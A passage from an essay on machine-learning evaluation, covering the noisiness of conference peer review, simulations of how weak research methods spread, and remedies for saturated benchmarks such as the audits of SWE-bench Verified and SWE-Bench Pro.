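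The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. They chose some accepted papers for talks and short "spotlight" presentations. One committee of each pair picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common, barely better than chance. This may be partly because the organisers also considered how widely a paper would appeal, but we would expect the same pattern if the strongest papers are as close in quality as the top entries on a leaderboard are in score.

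The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. If their errors are independent, this correlation is the reliability of the scores, which implies an r of about 0.8 in 2014 and 0.7 in 2021, and a truth-coupling of 0.74 and 0.77. But the committees can share errors. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Similarly, two committees equally impressed by a record score will agree. Duplicate reviewing therefore can't detect errors from proxies that all reviewers use, and these errors matter most to the argument about saturation.

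On the 2014 review form, reviewers also had to say whether a paper might have a major impact or was "incremental and unlikely to have much impact". The two committees' average answers had a correlation of only 0.27, about half that of their overall scores.

### Whether review scores predict influence

Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

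Restricted range may explain part of the difference. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a correlation weakens when one quantity varies little. Suppose scores and log citations follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, and the conference accepts the top quarter by score. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15, so restricted range probably explains much of the drop, but perhaps not all of it.

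Citations are also a poor measure of value. You and colleagues treat them as another proxy and use invented numbers to show how much a citation's meaning could vary between fields. In their example, one more citation in a field with good truth-coupling is as much evidence of value as 182 more in a large field with poor truth-coupling, or 130 more if random checks replace the published formula. A weak link between review scores and citations could therefore come from noise in either.

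Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' stated confidence in their reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and later attracts readers. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) studied more than 28,000 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Clearer writing, balanced visual presentation and active replies to reviewers were each associated with a higher chance of acceptance.

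This fits the idea that reviewers use signals that are easy to see, but it doesn't show that those signals are misleading. Clear writing is useful in itself, and careful researchers may also write more clearly.

### Whether papers have become harder to tell apart

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) comes closest to observing signal shrinkage at a real venue. It analyses the ratings reviewers gave ICLR papers before discussion. From 2023 to 2025, the rating scale stayed the same while the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 11,423. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less, with the variance of their ratings falling from 2.27 to 2.05, but the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. More papers received ratings close to the acceptance threshold, and the share of ratings that meant "clear accept" fell from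 12.0% to 7.8%.

In the fitted model, the noise-to-signal ratio of a single review rose from 2.73 to 3.58. If each paper gets four independent reviews, no one checks its claims, and whatever the reviewers agree on counts as its true value, this increase lowers truth-coupling modestly, from 0.77 to 0.73.

Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell from the ratings why papers' scores moved closer together. A larger share of submissions may have been average papers, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give high ratings. The data don't connect the change to saturated benchmarks.

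Their simulations show a larger deterioration by ICLR 2027. A paper in the top tenth by quality had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and 25% in 2027. Most of the deterioration in the final year came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper, which left 21% of simulated papers tied at exactly the acceptance line. These changes made the scores less precise regardless of how close the papers were in quality.

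A different study of ICLR gives less reason to worry. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used final scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often a second committee would reach a different decision. The estimate rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, which could easily be due to chance. When Huang held the committee size at two reviewers, the rise was 0.62 points a year and statistically significant, but about two thirds of it disappeared when Huang included papers withdrawn before a decision.

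The two studies agree on final ratings, where Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in noise. They found the rise in noise only in first-round ratings. Reviewers' ratings tend to converge during discussion, mostly because reviewers raise low ratings. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 after it.

More agreement among reviewers doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated typical rating changes without giving the reviewers any new information about the papers. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions may do better because authors' replies can correct a reviewer's mistake. But in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, discussion hardly changed the correlation between the two committees' average scores, which went from 0.575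 to 0.586.

Proxy error could also grow because reviewers have less time for each paper. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) assume that review noise rises with the number of papers under review. In their simulations, doubling the noise lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%. But their main analysis assumes that noise is extremely sensitive to workload, so that removing 10% of the papers would cut it by 57%. The ICLR and NeurIPS results don't suggest such a steep effect, since reviewers disagreed no more after submissions had more than doubled in one case and grown fivefold in the other.

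### How poor methods can spread without anyone choosing them

You and colleagues describe researchers who respond to incentives, but Smaldino and McElreath (2016) show in *The natural selection of bad science* that poor methods can spread even if every researcher is honest and nobody changes their behaviour to get ahead. They simulate 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, 10% of which are true. Laboratories can always publish a positive result from a new hypothesis but never a negative one. Each laboratory has a fixed level of effort, and higher effort reduces false positives but slows its work.

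From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of a laboratory that has published many papers, with small random changes. At the start, laboratories correctly identify 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. If effort falls to its minimum and everything else stays the same, the false-positive rate rises to 67%. A careless laboratory then publishes nearly nine times as many papers as a careful one, and about 88% of its findings are false, compared with 36% at the start.

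In the simulations, effort did fall towards the minimum. Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies and set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the value of a publication. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications. Careful laboratories could do better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the highest output of all. New laboratories copied these leaders, which is another case of selecting the best of many noisy results.

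In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and found a programming error that had made every laboratory use the initial replication rate instead of its own. In the corrected model, replication makes up nearly all research for a time because replications are easy to publish. Once effort has fallen far enough, careless new studies become more rewarding and replication declines again. The main conclusion still held, and the original authors published a correction.

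Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, question the assumptions by letting effort also improve a laboratory's choice of hypotheses. The share of its hypotheses that are true rises from 1% at minimum effort to nearly 25% at maximum effort. A careful laboratory that cuts its effort slightly therefore tests more false hypotheses, but it still recognises most of them as false, so it publishes less. High effort can therefore be stable, although a field that starts out too careless can still settle into low effort. Giving every laboratory good hypotheses regardless of effort doesn't help, because effort then no longer provides an advantage.

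Their result depends on true ideas being easier to publish than false ones. On a crowded benchmark, that advantage is small, so a researcher gains little from choosing ideas well.

*Open science and modified funding lotteries*, a follow-up to the 2016 model, questions the assumption that negative results stay unpublished, because more journals now accept them. Smaldino and McElreath themselves note that careers also depend on the quality of a researcher's work and the respect of colleagues. Their real-world evidence is 44 reviews of studies published in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve despite half a century of advice to use larger samples. The reviews show that a poor method persisted but not why, and none of the studies were in machine learning.

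### Whether saturation increases reliance on proxies

No study appears to have shown that reviewers or researchers rely more on proxies as a benchmark saturates. You et al. propose tests but haven't run any, and their case studies of fields such as wireless communications illustrate the argument without testing it. Oh's count shows that authors often make state-of-the-art claims, one of the most visible proxies, but not whether they do so more often as a benchmark saturates.

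A reviewer who allows for regression to the mean should give benchmark scores less weight as competing methods converge, and look for other evidence. A new idea or a careful experiment that isolates why the method works may be a better guide to the paper's value than its score, though a reviewer may instead rely on something less informative, such as a dense appendix. Researchers can also leave a crowded benchmark for a harder one, which restores the reward for real improvement.

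A direct test would compare papers on crowded benchmarks with papers on uncrowded ones from the same conference and year. If crowding makes reviewers rely on proxies, a record score or an impressive presentation should raise a paper's chance of acceptance more when the benchmark is crowded, even among papers whose gains held up equally well in later reruns. Researchers would also have to control for the number of submissions in each field, because popular fields may have both saturated benchmarks and overloaded reviewers, and either could have this effect.

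## Ways to make small improvements visible again

If a new method really is half a point better than its rivals, researchers can make the improvement easier to see by reducing measurement noise, using questions and scores that respond more to real differences, or moving to a benchmark where methods differ more. Conferences and leaderboards can also reward first place less, so that less depends on a ranking nobody can measure well.

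### Reducing the noise

Extra training runs are the most direct remedy and usually take the most compute. Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed about 11 seeds per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and calculate that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These figures are rough because they rest on a noise estimate from only three runs. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the noise runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of seeds needed to detect the 6.3-point effect could be anywhere from 3 to about 400.

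*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) calculates how many seeds are needed to compare speech models on how unequally they serve different groups of speakers. Detecting the same difference between two models takes 3 seeds for gender, 5 for ethnicity and 94 for accent, which the paper calls "more than anyone will train". The number also changed more than twofold with the amount of training data, so researchers can't assume that another study's number applies to theirs. A conference that required many seeds from everyone would favour the laboratories that can pay for them.

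Rerunning a finished model takes less compute than retraining it, but the compute still adds up. Bjarnason and colleagues need 9 runs per coding agent to detect a 2-point gain with 80% power, and 15 runs to detect it with 95% power. On SWE-bench Verified, 15 runs means 7,500 attempts for each agent.

Adding test items reduces the data noise, but someone has to write and check them. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, detecting a half-point lead with 80% power at a score of 80% would take about 50,000 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500. OpenAI selected those by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates, and at the same rate, 50,000 tasks would take about half a million reviews.

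Averaging over checkpoints takes far less compute, because a training run produces them anyway. Heineman and colleagues tested this when using small models to choose training data. They replaced the final checkpoint's score with the average of the last few checkpoints' scores. For the average of 30 benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy (the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order) from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging only the small models' scores gave 70.7%, so a laboratory gets most of the benefit before it trains a large model. Single benchmarks changed less, with decision accuracy rising by 1.6 points on HellaSwag and falling by 0.9 on SocialIQA.

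Averaging scores across checkpoints also helps a laboratory decide which training runs to stop early. At almost any point in training, a moving average of each run's scores predicted the runs' final ranking better than the latest scores did. But a run's checkpoints share one random seed and are tested on the same questions, so averaging them doesn't remove the noise from the choice of seed or questions.

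### Choosing questions that separate the models

When every leading model answers a question correctly, the question adds nothing to their ranking. Some questions make the ranking less accurate, because models' answers to them vary by chance or the answer key is wrong. Removing such questions can make a test rank models more accurately, even though the test is then shorter.

Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the top 16, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a test generated by a language model, keeping only six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points. If they chose the numbers 16 and 6 because those subsets did well, some of the gain is a winner's curse. A score on 16 subjects also covers less of a model's knowledge than a score on all 57.

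They suggest that a low ratio may help find faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, 10 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7, so this is weak evidence.

The best questions for one model may be useless for another. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, therefore choose questions for each model separately, as some computerised school examinations do for each pupil. They add one quantity to the logistic curve from the section on convergence:

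p = 1 / (1 + e^−k(a − d)),

where a and d are again ability and difficulty, and k is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. The information that a question gives about a model's ability is

information = k² p(1 − p),

which is largest when the model has an even chance of getting the question right. With equal discrimination, one such question is worth about 13 questions that the model gets right 98% of the time.

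Hofmann and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from 102 language models' answers to six benchmarks. Their procedure, Fluid Benchmarking, gives a new model one question, estimates its ability from the answer, picks the most informative remaining question for that ability, and repeats. The model's score is the final ability estimate, so a right answer to a hard question counts for more than a right answer to an easy one.

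The procedure was tested on checkpoints from six training runs and compared with ordinary accuracy on randomly chosen questions. With 100 questions per benchmark, a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark differed from its rank on a related benchmark by an average of 8.7 places under the procedure and 16.9 with random questions. Scores also fluctuated about two thirds less from one checkpoint to the next. On MMLU, the procedure gave better predictions and steadier scores than random selection with fifty times as many questions.

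Scoring by ability accounted for most of the improvement in prediction, while choosing the questions one by one made the scores steadier. Choosing them this way also avoids most faulty questions, which have low discrimination because strong models often "fail" them. On MMLU, a set of 100 chosen questions contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

Fluid Benchmarking also detected progress on a nearly saturated test. In the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag fluctuated around the same level, but its estimated ability kept rising. The method helps less when there are more questions. With 500 questions per benchmark, the average error in rank was 8.3 places instead of 9.1.

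The method is weakest for the newest models. It can't distinguish between questions that none of the 102 models could answer, so it gives them all the same difficulty, whether they are slightly or vastly too hard. A model stronger than all 102 soon reaches these questions, so someone has to keep refitting the difficulties with results from new models. Hofmann and colleagues also suggest stopping a test once the standard error of the estimated ability is smaller than the average gap between neighbours on the leaderboard. Tests stopped this way took about 20 to 80 questions. This rule saves money during training but is too loose for ranking neighbours, because the typical gap between them would be only about 0.7 times the standard error of the difference between their estimated abilities.

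Making questions harder can spread out scores, but a wider spread helps only if it reflects differences in what the benchmark should measure. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), language models tried to build benchmarks that rank other models correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 50 tasks, found that all the models it could see got full marks on 42 of them, and made the tasks stricter. The scores spread out, but the share of model pairs in the right order stayed at 35%. It rose to 55% only after Claude had also corrected wrong reference answers, added hidden tests for unusual cases and replaced several puzzles with debugging problems.

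### Using a finer score than accuracy

A small model that fails every problem scores zero, however close it came. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 100 and another gives it 1 in 1,000. They will nearly always get the same accuracy, although the first is clearly closer to solving the problem.

Heineman and colleagues instead measured bits per byte, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower scores are better. For a five-byte answer, the two models would score 1.3 and 2.0. The following table compares this measure with each benchmark's usual score. The signal-to-noise ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and decision accuracy measures how well the order of models with 150 million parameters predicts the order of those larger models.

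| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68% | 85% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
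| Average of 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where small models rarely produce a right answer. This remedy had the largest effect of Heineman and colleagues' three, and it requires no extra training.

But decision accuracy, as they define it, compares small and large models on the same measure. The table therefore shows that bits per byte ranks models more consistently, but not that the ranking matches the one users would see in the models' actual answers. Bits per byte also requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. And it rewards a model for assigning high probability to one particular correct answer, although a coding agent, for example, can fix a bug with code quite unlike the reference solution.

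### Replacing a benchmark: the case of SWE-bench

Developers of coding models moved to a harder benchmark in 2026, and within months they had to reconsider it.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects and checks each repair with tests that the model can't see. SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that passed OpenAI's review, followed in August 2024. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The leaders were also too close to rank. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the top two public entries each solved 396 tasks and that six more were within 14 tasks of them. Its statistical test found no significant difference within any of the 29 leading pairs it compared.

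OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4%, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct repair didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned.
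- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One task described a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so these rates don't apply to the other 362 tasks. This selection would also miss most tasks whose tests are so weak that wrong fixes pass.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test whether they had memorized the tasks. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later version of the software. These results show that the models were trained on some of the tasks or related material, but not how many points this added to their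 scores.

### Why faulty tasks matter most near the top

Faulty tasks do little damage while models still fail many sound ones. Suppose 82 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. Agent A is better at programming, but agent B has seen more of the original repairs and passes 15 of the faulty tasks, while A passes 5. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Sound tasks solved (A, B) | Faulty tasks passed (A, B) | Total (A, B) | Leader |
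|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agents | 209, 167 | 5, 15 | 214, 182 | A by 32 |
| Later agents | 410, 406 | 5, 15 | 415, 421 | B by 6 |

B solves 10 more of the faulty tasks than A in both rows. That lead hardly mattered when A solved 42 more of the sound tasks, but it decides the ranking once both agents solve nearly all of the sound tasks. Of the 85 tasks that the later version of A fails, 77 are faulty, so further gains must come mostly from guessing or remembering unstated requirements.

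Benchmarks for writing hardware designs have the same problem as coding benchmarks. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) found that 5% to 10% of tasks in the benchmarks it examined were ambiguous, and that a large fraction of the tasks models consistently failed were faulty.

Removing faulty tasks can also change the order of the models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* cites an automated audit that found problems in more than a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Removing those tasks raised average scores by 9.9%. When *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks it had flagged, some models' scores changed more than others', and not always in the same direction.

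### The successor

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. At Pro's launch, Scale Labs reported that most top models scored over 70% on Verified, while the best two on Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored only 23.3% and 23.1%. Pro left plenty of room for improvement, but a lead of about one task in 731 is too small to show which of those two models was better.

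The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, leaving much less room for improvement. OpenAI then audited Pro as well and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken. Five engineers per task, working separately, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

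If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound. A model scoring 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those must be broken. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. The engineers chose weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Models may have passed other broken tasks by guessing what the tests required or by reproducing a memorised repair. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI attached a warning about memorisation to GPT-5.5's Pro score when it announced the model.

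OpenAI now hopes experienced programmers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Keeping the tasks private would make them harder to memorise, but it would also make the scores harder to check. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI did not disclose the tasks or how it had vetted them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that gain is real.

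### Repairing a benchmark instead

Repairing a benchmark can take less work than building a new one. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging problems that AI agents had flagged. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The engineers spent less than an hour per task repaired or discarded, not counting the computing and the automatic repairs. The release also includes a harder set of 51 tasks, which leaves more room for improvement but is so small that a score of 50% has a standard error of 7 points.

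*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of fifteen benchmarks that researchers considered saturated. On most of them, wrong or ambiguous labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, but the models also made real mistakes on questions that researchers had stopped using to test them. With a clean answer key, a perfect model can score 100%, so the last few mistakes are the models' own. Correcting the labels doesn't reduce sampling noise, so ranking models that each make only a few mistakes still takes a very large test.

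Every repair creates another version of the benchmark, and scores on different versions can't be compared directly. *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses its own 618-task subset of Pro, so researchers now report scores on sets of 731, 642 and 618 tasks. Changing the test software can also make scores hard to compare, even if the tasks stay the same. When Epoch AI adopted better tools and higher token limits for its *SWE-bench Verified* page in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and the page's default graph now leaves out earlier results.

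The usual solution is to run some older models on the new version, as Epoch AI did. With enough models in common, researchers can estimate how much of a rise in scores comes from changes to the test and how much from better models. This takes computing time, and is impossible if a company has withdrawn the old model. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends printing the version number beside every score so that readers at least know which results can be compared.

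### Making less depend on rank

A leaderboard can show eight agents as tied if they are too close to separate. But ties don't always form neat groups, because A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is reliably better than C. In that case, the leaderboard can show the range of ranks each entry could plausibly hold. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend showing confidence intervals and the spread of the top scores beside the scores.

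Authors can match their wording to their evidence without new experiments. Oh suggests replacing "state of the art" with wording like "ranks first on this benchmark", and reporting how large the lead is and on how many tasks it holds. Reviewers should ask what a paper contributes before asking for a comparison with the latest record. Oh concedes that authors who write cautiously may lose out to those who don't, so he or she wants conferences to put the requirement in their checklists, as medical journals do for clinical trials. No one has tested whether this would change which papers get accepted.

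Requiring statistical significance is a stricter rule that can reject real improvements. With only three seeds, no gain can count as significant under Du's protocol, not even a text classifier's average gain of 1.03 points with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.20. Du warns against using the protocol to decide what gets published because it could exclude modest but useful changes.

More runs reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose a conference accepts a new method only if it differs significantly from the old one over 16 runs of each, and single runs have 1 point of noise. The conference will reject about 71% of real half-point improvements. Those it accepts will all appear to gain at least 0.7 points, so the published record will overstate them. If the conference instead published every careful estimate with its margin of error, four groups that each made the same comparison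 with 16 runs per method could combine their results to reach the 64 runs per method that Lehr's rule requires.

Reviewers could also check more claims directly, which corresponds to a higher verification rate in the model by You and colleagues. A conference can't test every paper the way the NanoGPT speedrun tests every record, but it could focus on papers whose main claim is a small lead.

Leaderboards can make such checks easier by publishing more. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of any audit, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked tasks, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI's two audits fell short of this norm because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task. The 618-task subset excludes only tasks with published evidence against them, and only one of its 113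 exclusions came from OpenAI's audit. If leaderboards also published each model's result on every task, readers could make paired comparisons themselves.

Finally, a benchmark's makers can decide in advance when to retire it. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the conditions for retirement at the design stage, before anyone knows which models will lead. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that companies later have little reason to give up a benchmark that makes their models look good, and that the benchmark's makers may want to protect their own reputation.

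San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to retire a benchmark, including saturation, leaked questions, many wrong labels and a task that no longer matters. If questions have leaked or are mislabelled, a partial retirement may be enough, in which the makers replace the bad questions and issue a new version. A benchmark whose task no longer matters should usually be retired completely. In either case, a public report should give the reasons, name an alternative and explain how to interpret old scores. If the makers have lost interest or refuse, a government agency or industry panel could issue the retirement notice, with a right of appeal.

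They deliberately set no numerical thresholds, preferring to let precedents build up. This avoids retiring a useful benchmark because of an arbitrary formula, but it also makes it easier for companies to argue for keeping one that favours them. The decision can also depend on which models are being compared. In Heineman and colleagues' data, for example, SocialIQA distinguished between the smallest models much better than between the largest, so developers could stop using it for large models and keep it for small ones.
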